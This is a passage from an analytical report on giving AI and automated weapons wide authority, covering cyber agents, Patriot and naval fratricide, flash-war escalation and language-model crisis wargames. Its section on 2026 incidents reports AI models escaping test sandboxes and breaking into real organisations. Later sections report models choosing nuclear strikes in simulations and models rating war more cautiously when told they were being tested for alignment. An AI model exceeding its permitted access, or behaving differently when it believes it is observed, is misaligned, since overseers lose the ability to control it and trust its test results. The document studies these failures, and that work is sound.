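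Very little of ECHOTRIBBLE depends on machine speed. The agents are supposed to stay hidden and reach systems with no outside connection. Those requirements are a reason to let them act without contact, however fast the enemy makes decisions, but not a reason to let them act quickly. The programme is also at an early stage. The Army's partner organisation selected one of 65 proposals on 8 October, with the contract still to follow. The planners had expected a prototype around 23 November, six months after the start of work, so that date has probably slipped.

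### Models that left their tests

Several AI models broke into real organisations in 2026 without being asked to. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Anthropic then searched about 141,000 records of its own cybersecurity tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) identifies the models as Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an unreleased research model. In August Anthropic found a fourth case, from January, involving an early version of Opus 4.6. Its first search had relied on AI agents, which had missed a whole set of records. An armed force that used agents to audit other agents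 could have the same problem.

*A New Claude‘s Sandbox Failure Shows How AI Can Rationalize Real-World Harm* (Paganini, 2026) summarises the explanation. A testing partner had misconfigured the environment and left it connected to the internet, and the models, which had been told that they were in a simulation, discounted signs that the systems around them were real. Anthropic judged this behaviour misaligned and reckless, but found no attempt to hide it in the four cases. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions in a separate case in Britain. A misconfiguration cannot explain that case, because the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given the model internet access.

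A limit on where a cyber agent may act works only if the agent can tell where it is, just as a drone must know its position to stay inside its box. In the misconfigured tests, people accidentally misled the agent about where it was, and in war an enemy could do so deliberately, for instance by making a hospital's network look like a military one. A barrier outside the agent's control, like a drone's separate flight controller, would guard against this by blocking connections to any address not on a list. People can misconfigure that barrier too, so the agent's own caution still matters.

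To measure what these models could do, Anthropic ran them without their usual cyber safeguards, so the cases overstate the danger of the public versions. The cases are more informative about offensive military agents, whose users would have to remove similar safeguards for the agents to do their job.

### What preparation can replace

The NCSC's November assessment is the main evidence against wide delegation in cyber defence. The agency wrote that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel", and judged that ordinary good practice would have stopped nearly all the attacks it had seen. Such practice includes installing patches, taking unneeded systems off the internet and requiring more than a password to log in. People can do all of this before an attack, with as much review as they like.

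Suppose an organisation faces 1,000 attempted intrusions a month and good practice stops 95 per cent of them. That leaves 50, or fewer than two a day. An agent that errs in 2 per cent of cases would make one mistake a month handling these, compared with 20 if it handled all 1,000. A person would have time to check its work on all but the fastest intrusions.

The assessment is less likely to cover skilled state intruders, however, because the NCSC learns mostly about attacks that victims notice and report. The attackers it described also used tools that a typical criminal could get. A week later, on 1 December, the agency published a more alarming post, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. Two AI models had solved the hardest hacking test that the AI Security Institute had built. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, the test contained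 no planted flaw, so the models had to find their own way in.

Defenders can use the same ability before attackers do. According to a Cipher Brief article, by early 2026 Claude had found more than 500 serious flaws in widely used open-source software, many of which experts had missed for decades. Someone still has to repair them. After the December result, the NCSC advised putting fewer systems on the internet and patching within hours. These measures are still preparation, but a large organisation could hardly patch that quickly without automatic installation.

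An intruder who exploits an unknown flaw will sometimes get in. The most useful response in the first minutes is to isolate the compromised machine. This requires a fast agent, which needs authority only over the defender's own network.

Poor maintenance may be a bigger reason than enemy speed for organisations to give AI agents wider permissions. In *Cyber chief*, the NCSC blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving old weaknesses open to AI-powered attackers, and expects such attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. Organisations can widen an agent's permissions in an afternoon, without the years and large budget needed to replace old systems.

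## Fratricide and mistaken targets

Unlike a cyber agent's mistaken isolation of a computer, a missile hit on the wrong target is irreversible. Premise 5 is that defeat is worse than such errors. To weigh the two, a commander needs to know how often fast weapons hit the wrong target, and whether they do so more often when they have a wider choice of targets. Much of the public evidence concerns fratricide, a mistaken attack on one's own or allied forces, because it usually leads to an official inquiry.

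### The Patriot losses of 2003

Patriot is a US Army air defence system with a radar, a control station and several missile launchers. An operator must authorise each shot in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft, killing three airmen.

The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait in March. Patriot's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and therefore as an attack on the battery. The jet's IFF (identification friend or foe) equipment, which answers coded radio queries from friendly forces, had stopped working. According to a press account reposted by the AI Incident Database, a power failure also disabled the cockpit warning light, so the crew did not know. The Tornado was descending fast, about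 16 miles from the battery. The account gives this distance as one minute's flying time, but at 500 miles an hour it would take nearly two.

According to Energy Daily, the Royal Air Force's inquiry also found faults on the ground. All coalition aircraft sent a second, unencrypted signal, but nobody had loaded the codes that would have let the battery read it. The battery's criteria for recognising an anti-radiation missile were generic, even though no Iraqi aircraft was flying with such a weapon. Criteria written for Iraq might have saved the Tornado without slowing the battery.

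It is less clear who or what made the decision. US Central Command (CENTCOM), which ran the war, said the crew fired "in perceived self-defense" and within its rules of engagement, according to Aerospace Daily & Defense Report. Hawley (2017), an Army engineering psychologist who had worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, implies in *Patriot Wars* that the battery was in automatic mode. He says commanders kept that mode afterwards and added a safeguard.

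As a safeguard, Patriot crews left their launchers on standby, so the system could not fire until someone made them ready. In early April, radar interference produced a false track that the software classified as a ballistic missile. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare, but the batteries were still in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. It launched Patriot's newest interceptor, which switches on its own seeker as it nears its target. With no missile to find, the interceptor hit a US Navy F/A-18 that was in the area.

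The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the secretary of defense, notes that Patriot had no general air defence role in the war. It could engage only ballistic missiles and, in self-defence, anti-radiation missiles. Its authority was narrow but allowed it to fire quickly, and it still killed three people.

The board's investigators blamed the main IFF system, which had performed badly in exercises for years, and weak links between Patriot and other radars, which could leave a battery "very much alone". They also faulted Patriot's "largely automatic" protocol. It suited heavy missile attacks, but Iraq fired only nine missiles at areas Patriot was defending. The investigators recommended safe return corridors for aircraft and more operator control.

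Hawley puts more weight on training. The Army had taught crews to trust the system without question and drilled them in routines, and he calls a highly automated system with a poorly trained crew a "de facto fully automated system". According to a 2003 Army briefing, officers had also trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years and lost some of their skill at keeping track of aircraft (Government Executive, *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems*, 2003). A general asked Hawley's laboratory how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic", which Hawley doubts anyone can do reliably.

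There was also a good case for the automation. Patriot engaged all nine missiles, and the investigators counted eight successes and one probable success. None of the nine caused casualties or damage. If some had carried chemical warheads, as the coalition feared, a commander might have accepted the loss of two aircraft to stop them. But the errors also slowed the defence. After the second loss, the Air Force barred Patriot crews from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence, and ballistic missiles often leave too little time to ask. Hawley says this took Patriot out of the fight and that it was only luck that no more missiles came.

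### When people decided

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time. Its crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter diving towards them, although the ship's data showed the plane climbing.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) blame the crew in *What is Human in Judgment?*, writing that the ship's Aegis system correctly identified a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected the identification under extreme stress. In *Machine Failing*, Ding (2024) uses the same shootdown as one of four cases to argue that flawed software development contributes to military accidents. Both could be right, because the system had the correct altitude but the large displays did not show whether a contact was climbing or descending, so a sailor had to compare successive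 numbers on a small screen during a gunfight.

The cruiser Gettysburg made a similar mistake in the Red Sea in December 2024. American aircraft had struck Houthi targets in Yemen that evening, and the Houthis had replied with drones and cruise missiles. Shortly before 2 a.m. local time, the captain fired two missiles at what he believed were Houthi cruise missiles. The targets were F/A-18 Super Hornets returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman. The crew of the first jet ejected just before the missile hit. The second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind the other jet.

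Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reconstructs the night from the Navy's investigation. The ship's identification friend or foe (IFF) system and the data link that shares aircraft positions had been failing for weeks. Sailors believed that both systems were working and that all friendly aircraft had landed, so they tagged the two jets "unknown". After the first shot, a voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." The strike group's battle watch captain did not give the order to hold fire until almost five minutes later.

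The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that investigators judged the decision to fire "neither responsible nor prudent". The Navy relieved the captain. The investigators also found that the Gettysburg had sailed with the carrier group on only seven of the previous 45 days. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) attributes the mistake partly to the lack of joint training and partly to a lack of "forceful backup", meaning that nobody on the cruiser challenged the mistake strongly enough.

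A person aboard each cruiser decided to fire, so human approval alone does not prevent these errors. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal attack, with exceptions for urgent defence. That rule would probably not have saved any of these four aircraft, because most of the firing crews had a minute or more. They lacked correct information, or the habit of doubting the information they had.

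### The losses of 2026

American forces have also lost aircraft to friendly fire in the war with Iran, but no official inquiry appears to have publicly explained any of these losses. Three F-15Es went down over Kuwait during an Iranian attack on the night of 1 March, US time, and all six crew members survived. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributes the losses to Kuwaiti air defences and says the cause was under investigation. The Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that one Kuwaiti F/A-18 shot down all three. Janes called the report uncorroborated. If it is right, a pilot probably decided to fire, and the incident is not evidence about automatic ground defences.

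An F-16 pilot ejected near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December. Slayton (2026) reports in *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’* that, according to CENTCOM's preliminary finding, another American aircraft had targeted the jet by mistake. The investigation is still open, and it is not yet clear whether a weapon hit the F-16.

### How more friendly traffic adds errors

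Suppose an air defence system tracks 1,000 aircraft, 10 of them hostile. It recognises 95 per cent of hostile aircraft, mistakes 1 per cent of friendly ones for hostile, and fires at every aircraft it identifies as hostile. On average, it will engage 9.5 hostile aircraft (0.95 × 10) and 9.9 friendly ones (0.01 × 990). About half the aircraft it engages are therefore friendly, even though it classifies 99 per cent of friendly aircraft correctly.

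Accuracy is the same throughout the table, and only the area changes. The narrow corridor contains eight of the ten hostile aircraft and little other traffic. The two larger areas add friendly aircraft but no hostile ones.

| Area covered | Friendly tracks | Hostile tracks | Hostile engaged | Friendly engaged | Share of engagements that are mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow corridor | 100 | 8 | 7.6 | 1.0 | 12% |
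| Original area | 990 | 10 | 9.5 | 9.9 | 51% |
| Twice the traffic | 1,990 | 10 | 9.5 | 19.9 | 68% |
| Ten times the traffic | 9,990 | 10 | 9.5 | 99.9 | 91% |

Expanding from the corridor to the original area leads the system to engage about two more hostile aircraft and about nine more friendly ones. If hostile aircraft were as common in the added areas as in the original one, the share of engagements that are mistakes would stay at 51 per cent, but the number of friendly aircraft engaged would still grow with the traffic. In the earlier cost model, a wide agent did worse because its error rate was higher, whereas here the error rate stays the same.

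Real error rates are much lower than 1 per cent, but friendly aircraft can far outnumber enemy missiles. The Defense Science Board counted 41,000 coalition sorties and nine missile engagements in Iraq, a ratio of more than 4,000 to one. Patriot mistakenly shot down two allied aircraft, or about one per 20,000 sorties, but those two shootdowns made up 18 per cent of its 11 engagements. With only two events, the true rate could be several times higher or lower.

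Allowing a system to attack more kinds of target has a similar effect to expanding the area it covers. Few friendly objects look like a ballistic missile on radar, but many look like an enemy jet, and many civilian lorries look like military ones. An agent with permission to attack anything that helps the enemy would have to sort through all of them. To keep mistakes to one engagement in 20 among the original 1,000 aircraft, the system could misidentify no more than about one friendly aircraft in 2,000. With ten times the traffic, the limit would be about one in 20,000.

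### Copies that fail together

Commanders often reduce errors by asking for a second opinion. Suppose two batteries must both classify an aircraft as hostile before either may fire. Each mistakes 1 per cent of friendly aircraft for hostile ones and misses 5 per cent of hostile aircraft. If their errors are independent, together they will wrongly engage one friendly aircraft in 10,000, or an average of 0.1 among 990. They will also miss about 10 per cent of hostile aircraft.

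If the batteries run the same software and 80 per cent of each one's errors come from a flaw that affects both, they will be wrong together about 0.8 per cent of the time. They will then engage eight friendly aircraft, so checking with a second battery removes only a fifth of the errors.

The Gettysburg's IFF fault was of this kind. A senior officer told The War Zone that it was "not just a cruiser issue" and affected the fleet's Aegis ships "across the board". A second cruiser with the same fault could have confirmed the mistake. Once the Navy found the fault, it could also repair it across the fleet, and it has spent more than $55 million correcting such problems since the incident. Copies of one AI model also share their errors, like the 100 identical agents described earlier. Americans for Responsible Innovation gives the example of a model trained on overhead pictures of Houston that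 does badly on pictures of Russia or Germany.

Like a second battery, a human check helps only if it adds information that the machine lacks. An officer who knows when the carrier's aircraft are due back has such information, but one who looks at the same faulty display adds little, however conscientious she is.

### Over-trust in machine advice

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine. Kahn and colleagues tested for it in 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 young, university-educated people from nine countries. Each person saw ten pictures of aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to judge from the wings and tail whether each was friendly. They usually then received advice from either an AI or a human analyst. They could then keep or change their answer.

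In the easier rounds with AI advice, whether the advice was right or wrong, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9 per cent of the time and the public 9.0 per cent. When the AI was wrong, the estimates were 8.3 and 18.2 per cent after adjustment for age, sex, AI background and skill at the task. Cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when told the adviser had been through extensive testing. The public barely distinguished between tested and untested advisers.

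Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice about 45 per cent of the time, which would make distrust a much bigger problem than over-trust. That figure is doubtful. They say they counted only rounds in which the AI contradicted the person's first answer, but they seem to have counted every easy round with AI advice. The 938 people did five easy rounds each, with AI advice in four-ninths of them, which makes about 2,080 rounds, close to the 2,108 in the comparison. If all those rounds were counted, many of the people who "rejected" correct advice had been right from the start and had no reason to change their answers.

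The result on over-trust is encouraging but limited. The cadets volunteered for a 12-minute survey and were not making decisions in the 23rd hour of a watch. Members of the public took the test three years earlier, before most people had used a chatbot. The design also could not measure what happens when a person wrongly takes the lack of a warning from a machine to mean that all is well, which is close to what went wrong on the Gettysburg.

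Kahn and colleagues point out that an organisation can also order its people to trust a system more than it deserves. The Army did this with Patriot, and a cadet's good judgment would help little under such an order.

### Targeting in the Iran war

The war with Iran has moved this argument from air defence to attacks on ground targets. The American military has reportedly relied heavily on its Maven system to find targets and pass them to commanders. Press reports say Maven includes Anthropic's Claude.

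A deadly strike on a school in Minab, in southern Iran, became central to the dispute. On 11 March a group of senators wrote to Hegseth demanding answers about the strike and other civilian casualties. In *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, Oliverio (2026) reports that witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to keep control of AI-enabled decisions. Americans for Responsible Innovation says that the campaign has produced documented targeting errors and that it is unclear whether analysts can assess the software's recommendations.

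The claim that AI caused the Minab strike remains an allegation. Public evidence does not show whether software proposed the school as a target, whether an analyst examined it, or how much time any analyst had. The cause matters because slower or narrower AI would not address every possible failure. An outdated map, a misread image, a weapon that missed or a hurried approval could each explain such a strike, and only some of these would become less likely.

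The tempo alone does not prove that review was shallow. At Lacey's figure of 13,000 strikes in 38 days, a thorough half-hour check of each target would take about 170 hours of work a day, or 22 analysts on eight-hour shifts. A large military could provide that many, or even the ten times as many needed if each check took five hours. Whether it did is less clear, since much of AI's appeal lies in saving staff. Kahn and colleagues cite an American corps that used Maven and 20 people to match the targeting performance of a 2003 cell that needed more than 2,000. Some of the people no longer needed might have caught mistakes.

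More strikes also mean more mistakes. Even if only one strike in 1,000 hit the wrong target, a campaign of this size would produce 13 such mistakes.

### Whether machines would make fewer mistakes

Supporters of wider authority can reply that tired, frightened people make these mistakes too, perhaps more often. The Vincennes is good evidence for this, because software tracking the airliner's altitude would not have reported a dive. Computers also do not tire during a long watch. Hawley, despite his criticisms, thinks that defending against a large salvo of ballistic missiles requires a lot of automation, and that crews who trust the system too little would be overwhelmed. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which is critical of autonomous weapons, credits Maven's image recognition with reducing analysts' errors, though it does not give error rates.

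The Gettysburg case does little to support the reply, because software with the same broken IFF and the same gaps in its data might have fired too, and sooner. The 2003 losses also do little to support it, since Patriot's own software produced both false classifications.

A fair comparison of software and trained crews would give both the same recorded tracks, including nights like the Gettysburg's, with failed IFF, missing data links and aircraft returning at unexpected times. It would have to report how many hostile aircraft each engaged as well as how many friendly ones, because a system that never fires would never shoot down a friendly aircraft. It would also need to include unscripted events, since according to Hawley, tests of Patriot's later software still produced incidents like those of 2003 when events departed from the script.

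The test would have to be large. If software makes no mistakes on *n* friendly tracks, statisticians can be 95 per cent confident that its error rate is below about 3/*n*. To show that it errs less often than once in 20,000, roughly Patriot's record in Iraq, it would have to handle 60,000 friendly tracks without a mistake. Testers could replay that many recorded tracks for software, but crews could work through only a sample. The result would hold only for the area and kinds of target in the recordings, so a commander who widened either would need new data.

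## Escalation control

Premise 5 is that defeat is worse than the errors that come with giving machines wide authority. An army can recover from shooting down its own aircraft, but the premise is harder to defend when the error is a war that grows without anyone choosing it. Escalation control is the ability of political leaders to decide whether a conflict grows or stops. Two nuclear powers that lose it could suffer far more than either would from losing a battle. Suppose wide authority for machines cuts the chance of defeat in a regional war by 5 percentage points and raises the chance of a nuclear war by 1 point. This is worth doing only if the nuclear war would be less than five times as bad as the defeat.

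### From flash crash to flash war

The term "flash war" alludes to the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when American share prices dropped by 5 or 6 per cent within minutes and recovered almost as fast. According to US regulators, an investment fund had set a program to sell about $4 billion of futures contracts, which are bets on the level of a share index, and to sell faster as trading volume rose. Fast-trading programs at other firms bought the contracts and within seconds sold them on to one another. This raised the volume, so the fund's program sold faster and the price fell further. A safeguard at the futures exchange then halted trading for five seconds, and buyers came back.

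Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, add a slower case that is easier to calculate. In April 2011 two booksellers' pricing programs drove an out-of-print biology textbook to $23.7 million on Amazon. One program set its price at about 0.998 times its rival's, and the other at about 1.27 times the first one's. Each round raised both prices by about 27 per cent, so a $100 book would pass $20 million in 52 rounds. Neither rule would have caused this escalation against a seller with a fixed price.

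Weapons that return fire can follow the same arithmetic. If one side's system fires *a* shots for every shot it detects and the other side's fires *b*, each full round multiplies the firing by *a* × *b*. At 1.2 shots each, the firing grows by 44 per cent a round and is 38 times as heavy after ten rounds. That takes 20 seconds if each round lasts two seconds, but ten days if each lasts a day, which gives leaders time to telephone one another. The firing rules determine whether the exchange grows, but a faster tempo leaves people less time to interpret it. A gun that fires only at incoming missiles adds little to this growth, because destroying a missile gives the enemy's system no new attack to respond to.

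Altmann and Sauer, a physicist and a political scientist, imagine two swarms close together during a political crisis. Sunlight glints off a surface, and one swarm's software classifies it as a rocket flame. The swarm may lose its drones if it waits, so it fires. The other swarm detects real shots and fires back. Officers on each side then find a record of an attack by the other, and neither record shows that the first apparent launch was a reflection. Neither side could have tested this encounter beforehand, because that would have required the other's software.

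The comparison with markets fails in two ways. The exchange had the authority to stop every trader at once, and the exchanges cancelled the most extreme trades that evening. Nobody can halt two armies at once or undo a strike, so war is more dangerous.

Trading programs can pass the same contract back and forth all day, but drones run out of ammunition and missiles take time to reach their targets. Ballistic missiles give 10 to 30 minutes' warning, and bombers and cruise missiles can take hours. During the Cold War, people used that time to check alarms that turned out to be false. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) describes the best-known case, in 1983, when a Soviet early-warning system showed an American nuclear attack and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported a malfunction instead.

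A fast skirmish does not automatically become a war, because leaders still have to decide how to respond. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone. President Trump approved air strikes and then called them off, saying they might have killed 150 people in response to the loss of an uncrewed aircraft. A flash war is therefore most plausible where weapons are very close together or act through computer networks, and where the first exchange kills enough people to make restraint politically difficult.

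### Escalation from tempo and from scope

Speed causes escalation when a system acts before anyone can reconsider. Even a swarm of autonomous weapons authorized only to return fire can escalate a conflict if it mistakes a reflection for a rocket.

A short delay before firing can prevent most exchanges caused by false alarms. Suppose the sensors of two opposing drone swarms together produce two false signs of attack a week, and 99 in 100 of these clear up within 20 seconds. Firing at once would start about a hundred exchanges a year, and waiting 20 seconds would reduce that to about one. In a real attack, a swarm that waited would lose some drones. A commander can accept that more easily than a ship's captain can accept a hit on the crew's ship, so the case for instant reaction is weaker for drones that are defending only themselves.

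The scope of an AI system's authority can cause escalation when it includes a new kind of target whose importance to the enemy the commander has not considered. Suppose an agent is ordered to end missile attacks on a port. After studying the problem for six hours, it sends drones against the bunker that directs the missiles. The same bunker relays orders to the enemy's nuclear forces, so the enemy's leaders conclude that a strike to disarm them has begun. An officer could have asked about the bunker during those six hours, but the order did not require the agent to consult her. A ban on attacking command bunkers would have prevented the strike, even if the agent had acted faster, while doubling the time would not have helped.

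Horowitz notes that some countries mix their nuclear and conventional command systems, which could put nuclear systems at risk even in a conventional war. Altmann and Sauer worry that swarms could attack nuclear command posts, or small vulnerable parts such as antennas and air intakes. They argue that the mere possibility of such a strike would make a nuclear-armed rival more nervous, even if the attacker had little confidence in it. A state would reduce the danger by keeping these off its machines' target lists, but only if its rival believed it had done so.

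### Who would take the risk

Altmann and Sauer expect rivals to copy one another's autonomous weapons quickly, because a weapon's autonomy comes mostly from software, which spies can steal and engineers can duplicate. They also see a temptation to attack deliberately, because swarms put no crews at risk, may be cheap, and are hard to stop once they arrive. Their claim about runaway escalation covers only conflicts in which both sides have such weapons. Chinese specialists, as described earlier, have reached similar conclusions about crises.

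Horowitz, a political scientist who later served as a Pentagon official, addressed escalation control in his 2019 article "When Speed Kills". According to GovAI's *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills*, a summary of a talk on the subject, he considers arms races and the stability of deterrence through two features of autonomous weapons: faster operations (tempo) and less human control over battlefield choices (persistence and scope).

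In his 2026 article, Horowitz argues that whether a government would use AI dangerously around nuclear weapons depends on its second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack. A government that is sure its submarines would survive gains little from automating its warning or launch systems and has a lot to lose from a fault, so it has less reason to take that risk than a government with a few missiles that an enemy might destroy. He suggests that North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, might be more tempted than the United States.

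The Soviet Union designed its Perimeter system as a form of standing authority that would survive the loss of the leadership. By most accounts, if Perimeter detected a nuclear attack and the General Staff did not respond, it would pass launch authority to local commanders. Historians disagree about whether the Soviets fully deployed it. The system may have made leaders less hasty, because they could wait out an uncertain alarm knowing that retaliation would follow if the alarm was real.

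Fast conventional weapons can create the same fear. Horowitz writes that if leaders believe an enemy's machines could defeat them before they had time to think, they may decide to launch on warning or delegate nuclear launch authority in advance. One side's decision to speed up its drones could therefore lead the other to delegate authority over far more dangerous weapons. The two-state game described earlier leaves this out because each side chooses only between narrow and wide authority for the same weapons.

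Horowitz acknowledges that there is hardly any evidence yet on how armed forces will use AI in nuclear systems, so his argument is mostly theoretical. His argument also concerns algorithms built for one task, whereas an agent with a broad conventional mission could threaten an enemy's second-strike capability without being connected to its own side's nuclear forces.

### Wargames with people

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, published in 2020 by the American research organisation RAND, describes a wargame in which human players commanded forces that included AI and autonomous systems. The speed of those systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. The players also changed the systems' autonomy settings to show resolve. An enemy might therefore interpret a higher setting on an adjustable control, like the one planned for Golden Dome, as preparation for an attack.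 The report concludes that crewed forces may deter better than uncrewed ones and that machines will probably be worse at understanding signals, particularly signals of de-escalation. One exploratory game can show that such escalation is possible, but not how often it would happen.

CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes a later experiment, a set of randomised crisis games in 2023 with experienced players, in which the level of AI had no observable effect on the strategies they chose. The earlier experiment found a larger effect, but the two results are compatible, because people may plan the same way whether or not an enemy has AI and still lose control once machines start shooting.

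### Wargames with language models

Most of the recent experiments put language models in charge. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) tested five models in three scenarios, with ten games for each combination. In each game, a single model played all eight fictional nations, which dealt with one another for 14 simulated days and chose from 27 actions ranging from peace talks to nuclear attack. The study scored every action, from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for nuclear use.

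None of the models de-escalated to a statistically significant degree over the 14 days, and all of them built up their armed forces. In the scenario with no initial conflict, GPT-3.5's average escalation score rose from 10.15 to 26.02. Nuclear attacks made up about 0.2 per cent of GPT-3.5's actions and none of GPT-4's. GPT-4-Base, a version without safety training, chose them 7 per cent of the time. All five models are long obsolete, and no military had prepared any of them for the job.

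Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, reran the peaceful scenario with Mistral-7B, a small open model with little safety training, to test whether users could make it less escalatory. Its average escalation score was 6.37. Lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's choices are, cut the score by 48 per cent, to 3.33. Prompting the model to consider de-escalation before each move cut the score by 57 per cent, to 2.76, and eliminated nuclear use. The experiment did not measure whether nations that escalated less achieved their aims, so it does not show how much restraint would disadvantage a nation in a contest.

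In a tournament reported in *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers through 21 games and 329 turns. Each model used tactical nuclear weapons in 64 to 86 per cent of its games. No model ever chose any of the eight options for conceding, which ranged from a minimal concession to surrender. After a nuclear threat or attack, the opponent backed down only a quarter of the time.

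Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's behaviour more than that of the other models. In games with no deadline, it usually held back, crossed the threshold of tactical nuclear use 17 per cent of the time, and lost all four games against the other models. In games with a set final turn, it crossed that threshold every time and won six out of eight. The games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so the deadlines may not explain the whole change. Still, a force that tested a model only in open-ended exercises could badly misjudge how the model would behave when it was about to lose.

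Payne also built accidents into the game. Occasionally the software replaced a player's choice with a more violent one, and only that player knew. Both of GPT-5.2's all-out nuclear wars happened this way, after it had already chosen extreme actions. Other accidents helped the side that had them. In one game, Gemini reasoned that an accident had made it look more reckless to its opponent than it was, and used this to hold on to territory.

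These results depend heavily on what the player is trying to do, as League and Dawson (2026), two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, found in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* They gave AI players a border dispute between two nuclear powers and let them set their own agendas. The players found ways out, even after one side, Red, received extra tactical nuclear weapons. When League and Dawson gave Red the open-ended objective of resolving the dispute on its own terms, the games escalated to nuclear use. But they played only a few games in each version. They also let players describe moves freely, where Payne offered a menu, and they don't know which difference produced the calmer games.

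### What simulated crises can show

All the language-model games are turn-based, and a model is not penalized for taking a minute to answer, so they provide almost no evidence about tempo. They are more informative about scope, because they show what a model does when given a wide range of actions, including nuclear ones.

The rates at which models choose nuclear options in benchmark tests are an unreliable guide to real crises. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a joint project of CSIS and Scale AI, put each question to eight models five times, for about 380,000 answers. In crises the models chose to use nuclear weapons less than 2 per cent of the time, but they threatened or used them in 8 to 23 per cent of answers, depending on the model. All five answers agreed on only 43 per cent of the crisis questions. On average, models chose nuclear options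 31 per cent of the time when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States. There was no human comparison group, and some of the gap between the two countries may reflect real differences in doctrine.

The wording of a test also affects its results. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) presented a nuclear launch as a move in an academic game because several models refused to answer when asked directly. Some models recommended the strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English.

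Telling a language model that it is being tested can lower its stated willingness to start a war. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models to rate that willingness from 0 to 100. Adding the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values" lowered the average from 20.7 to 7.3, and every model's score fell. The models mostly gave less weight to the chance of winning, while their concern about civilian deaths did not clearly increase. An armed force that told a model the purpose of its safety test could therefore approve a system that would behave quite differently in a war room.

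Simulated crises can show that a failure is possible and which instructions make it more common. Running a thousand games with one model precisely measures how that model behaves in that game, but repetition does not remove bias. League and Dawson compare it to weighing a steak many times with the butcher's thumb on the scale. The results also apply mainly to agents that advise on strategy. A drone swarm's targeting software does not model deterrence, and its part in a flash war would depend on its firing rules and sensors.

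### Automatic defence and programmed restraint

Some kinds of automation could make escalation less likely. If software confirms a launch in one minute where a crew needs four, leaders with a ten-minute warning have nine minutes to think instead of six. Horowitz makes this argument for early warning, provided the software is reliable and people do not overtrust it. An automatic defence that stops the missiles can also give leaders days to think. When Iron Dome intercepts rockets heading for a city, the Israeli government faces fewer deaths and less pressure to send in troops that night.

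Fast, narrow authority has these benefits, but it is not always stabilising. A shield over a whole country, unlike guns on a ship, could stop the few missiles that survived an attack on an enemy's nuclear forces. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted strict limits on missile defences in 1972 partly for that reason. If Golden Dome worked well enough to make Russia or China doubt its second strike, Horowitz's argument implies that that country would have more reason to automate its nuclear systems.

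It is also easier to program restraint into a machine than to demand it of a frightened crew. Supporters of autonomous weapons point out that a drone does not fear death and can wait to be hit before it fires. Elbaum and Panter found that a few dozen extra words greatly reduced escalation by language models, and they consider calls to keep these models out of national security work premature. But in Payne's open-ended games, GPT-5.2's opponents learned to expect its restraint and exploited it. Restraint that an enemy can predict works best alongside a defence that can still stop an attack.

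### Brakes

One side can stop a runaway exchange of automated fire on its own. The firing dies down when the two sides' response rates, meaning the shots each fires per shot it detects, multiply to less than 1. If the enemy's system fires 1.5 shots for each one it detects, a commander who limits hers to 0.6 brings the product down to 0.9. She could also set a pause, so that after a fixed number of shots her system may only intercept incoming weapons until an officer renews its permission to strike back. Her force will absorb more fire than it returns. But if the enemy keeps attacking after his machines' rules would have stopped them, someone on his side has chosen to continue, and her government can respond to a deliberate attack rather than a malfunction.

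States can also warn each other. After the Cuban Missile Crisis, Washington and Moscow set up a hotline, and their 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement set rules for encounters between their navies. Horowitz proposes an Autonomous Incidents Agreement, modeled on the naval one, under which states would share information about the autonomous systems they deploy. He expects it to work best in peacetime, and he thinks the naval agreement reduced risk only mildly. A state that reports a software fault also has to convince its enemy, who has seen only the attack, that the fault was real.

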